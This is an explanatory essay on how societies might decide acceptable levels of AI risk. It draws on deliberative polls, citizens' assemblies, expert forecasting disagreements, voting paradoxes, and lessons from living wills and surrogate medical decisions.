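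Averages hide differences between people. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked respondents to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. For each additional point on that scale, support for developing AI rose by about 0.2 points on the survey's agreement scale. A limit set at the average would apply to everyone, even though it would be too strict for people who are more willing to take risks and too loose for those who are more cautious.

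### Letting people think it over

A citizens' assembly gives people time to think about a question that someone answering a poll may never have considered. The organizers might write to 20,000 households chosen at random, get 1,000 volunteers, and choose 100 of them by lot so that the group matches the country in age, sex, education and region. The members spend several weekends hearing and questioning experts who disagree, talking in small groups with a trained moderator, and drafting recommendations. Ireland has held several assemblies, and France held one on climate change.

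A deliberative poll measures opinion more exactly. A random sample answers a questionnaire, reads a briefing checked by people on different sides, discusses it in small groups, questions a panel of experts and then answers the same questionnaire again. A second sample answers both times without the discussion. This comparison would matter a lot in a month like September 2026, when news could also change opinions. If support for a pause rises by 12 points in the first sample and 5 in the second, about 7 points are probably due to the deliberation and the other 5 to the news.

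The people selected can be unrepresentative, and the discussion can be unbalanced. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and time for questions. People's median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This is a large change for one evening, but these people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and half of them already put the chance at 50% or more. Without a comparison group or a different speaker, it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the arguments themselves. The event also changed how large people thought the risk was, which is different from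 how much risk they would accept.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has run much larger deliberations with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The political theorist Hélène Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met online in small groups in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants from several countries. Participants discussed questions such as whether chatbots should be open with users about being AI, how chatbots should handle cultural differences and what data they should keep.

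A deliberation with 100 members is too small to measure opinion precisely. In an evenly divided country, 100 randomly chosen people could split 60 to 40 by chance. The members also end up better informed than the public, so their conclusions are a guess at what the country would think after the same weekends of deliberation. Those conclusions may be a better guide than current public opinion for a norm that has to last, but people who never attended may not feel bound by that norm.

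### Voting on one another's statements

Online aggregation is cheaper and lets participants raise points that the organizers didn't think of. Each person can submit a short statement, such as "AI should never pretend to be human", and votes to agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. Participants don't reply to each other, which keeps arguments from escalating. Software such as Polis then compares the voting records, groups people who vote alike, and looks for statements that every group tends to support.

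Suppose 1,000 people fall into a group of 800 and a group of 200. If 90% of the large group and 10% of the small group support one statement, it has 74% support overall. A second statement has 70% support in both groups. A simple count ranks the first statement higher. But if the software multiplies the groups' levels of support, the first scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Multiplying protects minorities better than a simple majority does, though every way of combining votes has its own paradoxes.

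The method also favors vague statements. Nearly everyone can agree that AI should be safe, but a statement that no company should take more than a 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction will divide or puzzle people. The method is therefore likely to produce statements of values, which a company can accept without giving up any options.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to collect principles for a chatbot from roughly 1,000 Americans. Anthropic then trained a model on those principles. According to Landemore, this model was less biased in some areas than the one trained on principles written by Anthropic's staff. But a small internal team, with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026.

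### A chatbot's behavior and a company's risks

OpenAI has mostly asked the same kind of question. In 2023 it paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the program, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could do. In 2025 OpenAI had more than 1,000 people around the world compare answers to difficult prompts, and checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It found broad agreement and revised some passages where people disagreed with the spec. That same year, Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

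None of these exercises was about whether the company should train a more dangerous model, how long it should wait or when it should stop. Asking how a chatbot should behave is worthwhile, and companies can easily act on the answers. If people dislike the result, the company can change it the next month. If they disagree with one another, it can let each user choose a blunt chatbot or a tactful one. But a company can't set the risk of extinction separately for each user, and a mistake about it may be permanent. Acting on the answers would also cost the company more, since a six-month delay could lose it the market to a rival, whereas making a chatbot politer improves the product.

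So consulting the public about a chatbot doesn't tell a company what people think of the risks it takes. The company could use the same tools to ask about those risks. For example, it could describe a model that finds flaws in most critical infrastructure, give the arguments for and against releasing it, and have people vote on whether to release it only to defenders, only after an outside review, only if rivals agree to wait as well, or never. The answers would be specific enough for an executive to notice when she was going against them.

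### A worldwide consultation run by AI companies

In August 2026 Landemore proposed something far more ambitious in *Noema*, a magazine of ideas. She would prefer citizens' assemblies in as many countries as possible, leading to a global one, but fears there won't be time. Her plan therefore has three stages, each slower and more thorough than the one before:

1. Within months, AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft constitution, showing where regions disagree.
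2. People from around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems moderating, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the text.

Landemore turns to the companies because nobody else has regular two-way contact with so many people. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. If AI develops as fast as some expect, at least the first draft will exist. Her questions about what AI should never do and who should govern it are much closer to high-risk decisions than the companies' own exercises have been.

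She admits that a draft based on chatbot users would leave out much of humanity and have limited legitimacy. She answers that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected these rather than discarding them. That is a fair defense of an imperfect start, but those corrections took generations. A company could cite the first draft as the world's approval for a release long before the second and third stages could correct the draft.

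Bias in the models is another problem. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average person's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. The models also tended to understate moral differences, which a summary can do even when it is accurate. If 30% of people want AI development to stop, the summary "most people welcome AI, though some have concerns" is true but almost useless, because it leaves out how many people object and what they want.

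Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions they considered and dropped. But a few companies would still control all the models, and models trained on similar text may share blind spots. A simple check would be to publish the answers with names removed and have independent researchers read a random 1,000. That is enough to estimate, within about three percentage points, the share of people who want a halt, and to see whether their view is played down in the summary.

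The finished constitution would inform companies and governments without legally binding them. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which has gained influence over decades. She also imagines that those who refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chips, though somebody who controls the chips would have to agree to that.

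### People nobody can ask

No survey can reach people who aren't born yet, but a proxy can speak or decide on their behalf. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews how public bodies take account of long-term effects and makes recommendations that they must answer publicly. An AI company or regulator could appoint someone similar, with the right to see risk assessments, demand written reasons and perhaps delay a decision.

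A proxy of this kind can raise interests that everyone else in the room would find it convenient to forget. She can't report what future people want, because they have no wishes yet, and they can't correct or dismiss her if she gets it wrong. Even relatives who have known a patient for decades often misjudge what treatment he would choose. A proxy for the unborn is most justified in defending things that almost any life would need, such as a habitable planet and the freedom to change course. She has much less basis for claiming that future people would gladly accept a 2% risk of extinction for better medicine. A norm could reflect this by letting her object to a risk but not consent to one.

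Children have wishes, and older ones can explain them well, but polls of adults leave them out. Children also have more at stake. If AI had a constant 0.5% chance of killing everyone each year, a 10-year-old would face about a 30% risk over the next 70 years, and a 70-year-old about 7% over the next 15. But the 10-year-old would have longer to enjoy any benefits, and a 50-year delay would make her wait for them until she was 60. Parents are natural proxies, though they have their own interests, such as getting a new treatment in time for a sick relative. Asking teenagers directly would at least show where they disagree with their parents.

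The largest group of absent people is adults who haven't been asked. Most of the polls described here cover Americans, and Anthropic's interviews reached 159 countries but covered only people who already use Claude, so people outside the United States who never use AI are mostly left out. They don't need a proxy, because they can be asked directly. Interviewing 1,000 people in each of 20 countries, in person and in their own languages, would cost $2 million at $100 an interview, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing.

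## Why is it so hard to agree on the principles?

If twenty thousand people were interviewed, their opinions would all differ, and somebody would still have to turn them into one text. Some people would think AI is far more dangerous than others do. Those who agreed about the danger could still disagree about what to give up to reduce it.

### Eight weeks of argument

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested whether a long discussion would bring estimates of the danger from AI closer together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the test. The institute recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The participants read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks.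 The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover. The median skeptic put it at 0.10%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The debate may have had little to do with even this change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention AI had started getting from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

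The institute picked participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general. But each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the gap lasted.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. In the institute's example, a skeptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks a question like this has a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would raise her estimate to 3.4%, a big change for her but still far below 25%.

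The groups agreed on more than you would expect from these numbers. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the death of half the population. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

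Agreeing on a rule would not necessarily settle this disagreement. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the skeptics' 0.12% is about 16 in a million per year, and the worried group's 20% is about 1 in 350. Under the British nuclear regulator's limits for members of the public, 1 in 350 is unacceptable. Sixteen in a million falls in the middle range, where an operator may continue but must keep reducing the risk as far as is practicable. If both groups adopted those limits, they would agree that AI needs more safety work but disagree about whether to stop. One skeptic went further and saw no reason for "difference in the policy response" between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying.

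Past accuracy doesn't show whom to believe. In 2022 the institute collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. The survey of May and June 2026, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that killed more than a tenth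 of humanity within five years. The median forecast was 2% if AI was still merely a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it could match the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. Two experts who accepted both estimates could still differ almost fivefold on the overall risk if one expected slow progress and the other fast.

Experts and superforecasters now give fairly similar odds of a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's figure was 35%, so people who want strict limits on AI don't necessarily expect more harm from it than experts do.

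Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in eight years of Lex Fridman's podcast, on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared. They used several language models to break the guests' arguments into steps and find where opposing arguments diverged. On existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and only 11% about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks there may be no second chance after a failure.

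That 11% probably understates how much values matter to a decision norm. Two people can argue for hours about whether AI is dangerous without mentioning what they would give up to make it safer. When Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio discussed jobs on the podcast, they agreed that AI would eliminate many of them. Two of their four basic disagreements were about values, including whether a change that is good on average warrants urgent help for the people it harms.

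### What people would give up

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether to delay a powerful AI system, because they differ on whose lives to count. Suppose everyone accepts that a one-year delay would postpone new cures and lead to 5 million deaths (an invented figure). Someone who counts the 8 billion people now alive equally would want the delay to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 1,600, because that share of them would die from the delay. Someone who also counts future people, and expects 8 trillion lives in all, would accept the delay for a reduction of 1 in 1.6 million. A patient who will die this year without a new cure, and who gives the cure a 30% chance of saving her, would want a reduction of about 30 percentage points if she thought only of herself.

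Other values can't be measured in lives. An official who thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be almost as bad as a catastrophe will want to know what China would do during the year. People who care most about liberty may disagree with each other. One might hold that a government must prove a danger before it forbids research, and another that a company must prove its system safe before it exposes people to it. When nobody can prove either, as is usual with AI, they want opposite rules.

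Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. If the question of which principles to adopt has one, then some of the people who disagree about it are mistaken about what matters, and further argument could in principle help them. A vote would also be evidence about which answer is correct. The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, showed that a majority can be more likely to be right than any one of its members. If 101 people judge independently and each is 55% likely to be right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if a common bias makes each only 45% likely to be right, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. An executive who is sure she has the correct answer also can't prove it to colleagues who are just as sure of the opposite. This is a reason to avoid steps that nobody could undo if she turned out to be wrong.

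If moral questions have no correct answers, people can still get facts wrong or contradict themselves, but they can't be mistaken about how much a future life counts. Writing the principles is then more like dividing a shared inheritance than solving a problem. The fairness of the procedure matters more because the result can't be checked against an independent standard. An executive who overrode everyone else couldn't hope to be proved right by later moral progress.

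Many people are unsure what matters, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. One response is to weight each moral view by how likely you think it is to be right. Someone who is 99% confident that only living people count, and gives a 1% chance to the view that all 8 trillion lives do, would act as if about 88 billion lives were at stake. She would accept the year's delay for a reduction in risk as small as 1 in 17,600. If she ignored the view she almost entirely rejects, she would want a reduction 11 times larger. The method also requires a common scale for all moral views, and it is hard to see how to put a view about rights on the same scale as a view about numbers of lives.

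The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested imagining a parliament instead. Each view gets seats in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. The delegate for a view with one seat in a hundred couldn't dictate the length of a delay, but could trade votes on other matters for whatever matters most under that view, perhaps a ban on irreversible steps. A real drafting committee could work similarly. But this kind of compromise appeals mainly to people who have doubts, and someone who is certain that each month's delay kills patients has little reason to take part.

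### Two conditions, three votes

A group can contradict itself even when all its members apply the same test. Suppose a panel of three will approve a model's release only if the risk is low and the benefit is large.

| Panel member | Is the risk low? | Is the benefit large? | Approve release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Ines | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

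Each member is consistent, but the majority finds that the model meets each condition and still rejects it. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe the same pattern in a court where three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. They had earlier proved that no method, including majority voting, can always give complete and consistent answers if it allows any consistent opinions, gives everyone equal weight, and decides every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

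The panel could vote on each condition separately and approve the release if both pass, but it would then approve a release that two of its three members oppose. It could instead vote only on the release, which would block the release without giving the company a coherent reason. A norm should specify in advance which vote counts, because otherwise the chair can choose after finding out how the members lean. When the danger is extinction, voting on the release seems safer, since approval then requires a majority who each think the model meets both conditions. The company would still know what to do next, because a safer model would win over Ines and better evidence of the benefit would win over Tom.

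The contradiction becomes more likely as a list of conditions gets longer. If 70% of a large group think the risk is low, 70% think the benefit is large, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 49% will accept both. Saunders's list has eight principles. If 90% of people thought a release satisfied any given principle, and their opinions on the different principles were unrelated, only 43% would think it satisfied all eight.

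A third option creates another problem. Suppose the panel can release the model to everyone, release it only to people who defend computer systems, or hold it back. Maya prefers the options in that order. Tom likes the restricted release best and the general release least. Ines most wants to hold the model back and least wants a restricted release, which she thinks gives a few firms too much power. Maya and Ines therefore prefer a general release to a restricted one, Maya and Tom prefer a restricted release to holding back, and Tom and Ines prefer holding back to a general release. Whatever the panel chooses, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. If the panel votes on two options and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so the chair can decide the result by choosing the order.

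The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever voting system fully escapes such problems. He considered methods that take each person's ranking of three or more options, whatever the rankings happen to be, and produce a ranking for the group. He wanted the method to meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
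- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

According to Arrow's theorem, no method can meet all three conditions and always produce a proper ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that some scholars conclude that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea, while others think it unreasonable to insist on all the conditions. Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel, and a method that lets people grade each option can avoid Arrow's result.

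The theorem is less discouraging for a cap on risk, because people's opinions about a cap usually fall along a line from strict to loose. If everyone likes a cap less the further it is from their favorite, majority votes can't go in a circle. Suppose five people favor caps of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. The middle cap, 1 in 100,000, would beat any of the others in a one-on-one majority vote. A group may find it easier to vote on a number than on a package of conditions, even if its members are far apart on the number.

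### Words that everyone can sign

A group can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing wording loose enough for everyone to accept. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities, nonprofits and elsewhere whether leading AI developers should adopt each of 50 practices. On average, the experts agreed with all 50. They disagreed in only 4.5% of their 2,285 ratings, and 98% of respondents supported risk assessments before release and outside audits of models.

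Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised these figures, and they see the agreement as a starting point for more detailed work. For instance, pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities scored 1.6 on a scale from −2 to 2, but it remained unclear what a company should do when it found them. Some practices that would require a company to give up secrecy or speed scored lowest. Notifying other developers before releasing a powerful model scored 0.4, and not releasing models much more capable than any existing one scored 0.6. Company staff rated notifying a government 0.5 and academics rated it 1.5, but the sample included only 13 academics, so the difference could be due to chance.

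The Asilomar principles came out of a 2017 conference of AI researchers and industry leaders. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organizers condensed a long list of views into draft principles, revised them after surveying the attendees, and had small groups at the meeting propose further changes. They kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. One reads, in part, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities".

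Two of the people who signed it interpreted this principle differently. Yampolskiy thought we should assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Dan Weld, a computer scientist, agreed with the words but worried that they implied superhuman AI was coming soon, which he considered a distraction from problems such as job losses. The principle would have done little to resolve their disagreements if they had sat on the same release panel. A 90% rule, like online voting on statements, tends to favor vague wording over specific limits.

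Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, cites a count of at least 84 sets of AI principles and a review that found many had converged on ideas much like those of medical ethics. He thinks this convergence hides disagreement, because people can sincerely accept "fairness" or "dignity" but mean incompatible things by it, and they find out only when they have to apply the word. Compared with medicine, he argues, AI development lacks a common aim, a long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and strong legal accountability. Vague principles can also do harm, because a company's public commitment to them gives policymakers a reason not to regulate. Governments have passed more AI law since 2019, but his point about words still applies to a test like OpenAI's for whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

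Even clear principles can conflict. Communications of the ACM's *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles* separates things we value for their own sake, such as autonomy and avoiding harm, from things we value as means, such as transparency. Means can be replaced, so if publishing test results would help attackers, a company could show them to a trusted reviewer instead. But suppose scientists need personal data to build a system that diagnoses a dangerous contagious disease. Asking everyone for consent would delay the system and lead to more infections, while using the data without consent would violate people's autonomy. Listing both values as principles doesn't settle which should come first. An organization can at least say beforehand which it would put first, but few lists of principles include this.

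The word "catastrophe" looks precise, but its definition varies. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, counted an outcome as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave each of 18 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing such an outcome within five years. In the 2023 debate, a catastrophe had to end humanity or permanently cripple it. If a company promised to keep the chance of "catastrophe" below 1%, many experts using the first definition would say the industry was already far over the limit, while the median skeptic using the second would say it was well under.

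### Agreeing on less

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks courts often handle deep disagreement by becoming more specific. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes people who agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. He opens his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* with John Stuart Mill's similar observation that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary aims.

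People could support the same release norm for different reasons. Suppose the rule is that no company may release a model that can hack into power stations until independent testers have tried and failed to get around its safeguards. A philosopher might support this for the sake of future generations, a parent for the sake of her children, a general because he fears sabotage, and a libertarian because nobody asked his permission to put him at risk. They don't need to accept one another's reasons, and they can check together whether the testing took place.

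But their agreement may not extend to the next case. If the next model could cure a disease and also help someone create one, the libertarian and the philosopher might disagree, and they would have no shared principle to consult. AI companies make too few decisions of this size to build up precedents, as courts do over thousands of cases. *The Age of Mixed Results*, a review in The New Republic of one of Sunstein's books, raises another objection, that judges owe the public an account of their reasons. AI companies seem to owe one too. If risks must be justifiable to each person who bears them, the farmer who gains little from AI deserves more than being told that several experts agreed on a result, each for their own reasons.

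Sunstein also sees a use for vague words. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) argues that agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" is crucial to making a constitution, while agreement on particular practices keeps it working. Courts supply much of the detail in a constitution, but an AI company that adopts a vague principle usually supplies the detail on its own, which makes the vagueness more dangerous.

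People who can't agree on a limit may still agree on who will apply it, what evidence that person must see and how long she has. They are more likely to agree early, before they know which releases the procedure will block, but they will still try to predict its results. Estimates of the danger range from 0.12% to 20%, so the choice of who estimates the risk can decide the outcome, and people end up arguing about that choice instead of the limit. It would help to let each side name one estimator and have those two choose a third, but the third person's judgment would often be decisive.

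The least ambitious remedy is a short list of prohibitions that nearly everyone accepts. It might forbid releasing a model that would let an untrained person make a pandemic virus, hiding dangerous test results from the government, or building a system its operators couldn't switch off. Both groups in the 2023 debate could probably sign such a list, and a breach would be fairly easy to recognize. But the list would leave out most of the hard cases, such as whether GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were good enough. Companies might also treat anything not on the list as permitted.

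### Who holds the pen

Whoever writes the first draft has a lot of influence over the final version. At Asilomar, the organizers chose the initial list, which participants could then amend and vote on. A company that writes or negotiates its own rules, as several did for the voluntary commitments that the White House announced in 2023, can propose tests that its models already pass. The leading company might favor expensive safety requirements that smaller rivals can't afford, while a company that is behind might favor a pause. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but outsiders should look especially closely at the details that benefit the proposer.

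Bargaining can produce a text worse than any of the negotiators would have written alone. Suppose three companies are negotiating a safety rule, and each wants an exemption worth 5 to itself. Each exemption would harm the other two companies by 2 apiece and the public by 4. If they vote on the exemptions one at a time, each fails by two votes to one. But two of the companies can agree to vote for each other's exemptions as a package. Each then gains 5 from its own exemption and loses 2 from its partner's, for a net gain of 3. The third company loses 4, the public loses 8, and the package passes by two votes to one. Separate votes on each clause would make such deals harder, since a partner could break its promise on the second vote, but they would also bring back the risk of the group contradicting itself.

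The way a group combines its members' proposals affects how honest they are. If the group averages the proposed caps, a member who wants a looser cap than most, say 1 in 1,000, has a reason to ask for 1 in 10 to pull the average toward her. If the group takes the middle proposal, exaggerating gains her nothing, because a proposal already looser than the middle one doesn't move it by becoming looser still. She could still gain by recruiting friends to the committee, so the rules for membership matter as much as the rules for voting.

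The absent stakeholders are also at a disadvantage because the companies can usually carry on if the talks fail. People who want stricter rules therefore have to offer concessions to get any agreement at all, while a company that likes things as they are can keep asking for another round of comments. If no company could train a larger model until the parties had agreed on a text, the companies would have more reason to hurry. Both they and the patients waiting for a cure might then accept a text with serious gaps.

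## What happened when medicine and the military wrote hard choices down?

Instructions written in advance settle very little until somebody has to act on them, perhaps years later, when the people who wrote them can't be consulted. AI companies have only a few years' experience with this. Hospitals have much more, because American patients have been leaving written instructions for their doctors since the 1970s. Several American states have also written rules for rationing ventilators in a pandemic, and every new British prime minister leaves orders for what to do if a nuclear attack destroys the government.

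### Five things a living will needs

In a living will, a person states which treatments she would want if she could no longer decide for herself. She usually fills in a form, which might include questions about whether doctors should restart her heart, or keep her on a ventilator if she is permanently unconscious. The form takes effect only when doctors judge that she can't decide and that it covers her condition. She can also sign a durable power of attorney to name a proxy who would decide for her.

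Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argue that living wills have failed and that better forms won't save them. For living wills to work as their supporters hope, five things have to happen:

1. People write them.
2. They know what treatment they will want.
3. They state it clearly.
4. The document reaches whoever is deciding.
5. Those people understand it and follow it.

The document fails if any one step fails. If each of the five steps independently went right 80% of the time, only about a third of people (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would get what they wanted through the document.

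About 18% of Americans had a living will at the time. In one study of dialysis patients, all of them thought a living will was a good idea, but only 35% had one. Some of this is procrastination, but many people seem to prefer that others decide for them. In two large studies, 71% and 78% of patients would rather have their family and doctor make the final decision about resuscitation than follow the patient's stated preference. People who are asked to write norms for AI may likewise care more about who decides than about what the rule is.

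People who write living wills have to predict what they will want in a situation they have never been in. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a combined analysis of 11 studies, which found that 71% of preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same over periods as short as two years. In another study, patients wanted less treatment after a hospital stay, but three to six months later they wanted almost as much as before. Wording also affected people's choices. When researchers described a treatment negatively to 201 elderly people, 12% chose it, and when they described it positively, 30% did.

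Living wills were also hard to write clearly. When Schneider asked people what theirs said, the most common answer, in full, was "It says I don't want to be a vegetable." The first forms were so general that doctors couldn't apply them. Later forms were long questionnaires that covered more situations than patients could understand. The "values history" came next, in which patients described their overall beliefs and left doctors to work out what those beliefs implied. Anyone drafting principles for AI faces the same tradeoff between making them specific and making them easy to understand.

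Many living wills were missing from hospital charts. A team checked the charts of 182 patients who had completed a living will before admission and found the form in only 16%. Even an order in the chart may not match what the patient wants. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which the orders in medical records agreed with patients' expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time.

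The fifth step often failed because living wills typically apply once a patient is dying, and doctors and families were slow to conclude that she was. Their slowness was understandable. On the day before death, the typical patient with heart failure still has, by the usual estimates, an even chance of living another six months. By the time everyone agreed that a patient was hopelessly ill, further treatment looked pointless with or without a living will. A norm that applies only once an AI system is clearly catastrophic could fail in the same way, because decision-makers might sincerely believe at each meeting that they hadn't reached that point yet.

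### How well do proxies know what patients want?

When a patient has left no usable instructions, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 studies of how accurately relatives and other proxies predict such choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and their proxies separately tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the proxies were right 68% of the time. Random guessing would get half of any yes-or-no questions right. Proxies whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin.

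Talking about it beforehand didn't improve the predictions either. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, suggests that such talks only make proxies less likely to say they don't know. That could make things worse, because a proxy who is confident and wrong has no reason to ask anyone else. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that proxies and patients may also differ in how much risk they like to take, which could explain some mistakes even when the proxy understands the patient. An AI executive could likewise know exactly what the public wants and still accept a gamble on its behalf that most people would refuse.

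Fagerlin and Schneider describe a randomized trial in which relatives who could read the patient's living will predicted her wishes no better than relatives who couldn't. But emergency room doctors, who had never met the patient, did better with the document than without it. Written instructions may be most useful to people who otherwise know nothing about the wishes of those they decide for. AI executives are closer to the doctors than to the relatives, because they are strangers to nearly everyone their decisions affect.

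Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested whether one general rule could do as well as a proxy. Surveys had found that most Americans would want life-saving treatment if it gave them even a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. The researchers applied this rule to every patient, however unusual. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and proxies were right in 78.4% of the same cases. (Both figures are probably higher than the 68% because these scenarios were easier.)

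The result is encouraging for public surveys about AI, because a crude summary of what people generally want did as well as someone who knew the patient. It is less encouraging for people with minority views. In one of the surveys behind the rule, 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule would always give the wrong answer for anyone who disagreed.

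### Two trials and a long dispute

*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reports on SUPPORT, an American project that was the largest early attempt to bring treatment closer to patients' wishes. The researchers first observed 4,301 patients in five teaching hospitals for two years. Only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation. The researchers then ran a trial with another 4,804 patients, randomly choosing which groups of doctors would get help. Those doctors received estimates of each patient's chances of survival, and a specially trained nurse met repeatedly with the patient, family and staff to find out what the patient wanted and encourage planning.

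None of the five outcomes the researchers hoped to change improved. Patients in the two groups spent about the same time in intensive care and reported similar pain. About as many patients discussed resuscitation with their doctors when the nurse was involved (40%) as when she was not (37%). In *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000) considered ten explanations from critics, including that doctors had found the nurses too easy to ignore, and concluded that none could account for the failure. They left for a companion paper an eleventh explanation, that it was a mistake to try to improve care one patient's decision at a time.

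A smaller trial in Melbourne, reported in *The impact of advance care planning on end of life care* (Detering, Hancock and colleagues, 2010), had much better results. It enrolled 309 hospital patients aged 80 or more and offered half of them a planning conversation. A trained nurse or other health worker spent about an hour in total with each patient, usually with family present, discussing what mattered to them and what treatment they would want. The program also put patients' wishes where doctors would find them and taught the doctors how the program worked.

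Within six months, 56 of the patients had died. Doctors had known and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 who had been offered planning (86%), compared with 8 of the 27 who hadn't (30%). Across both groups, doctors followed the patient's wishes in 33 of the 36 cases where they knew them. Nobody had known what the patient wanted in 20 of the 23 cases that counted as failures, so on these figures, not knowing patients' wishes was a much bigger problem than disregarding them.

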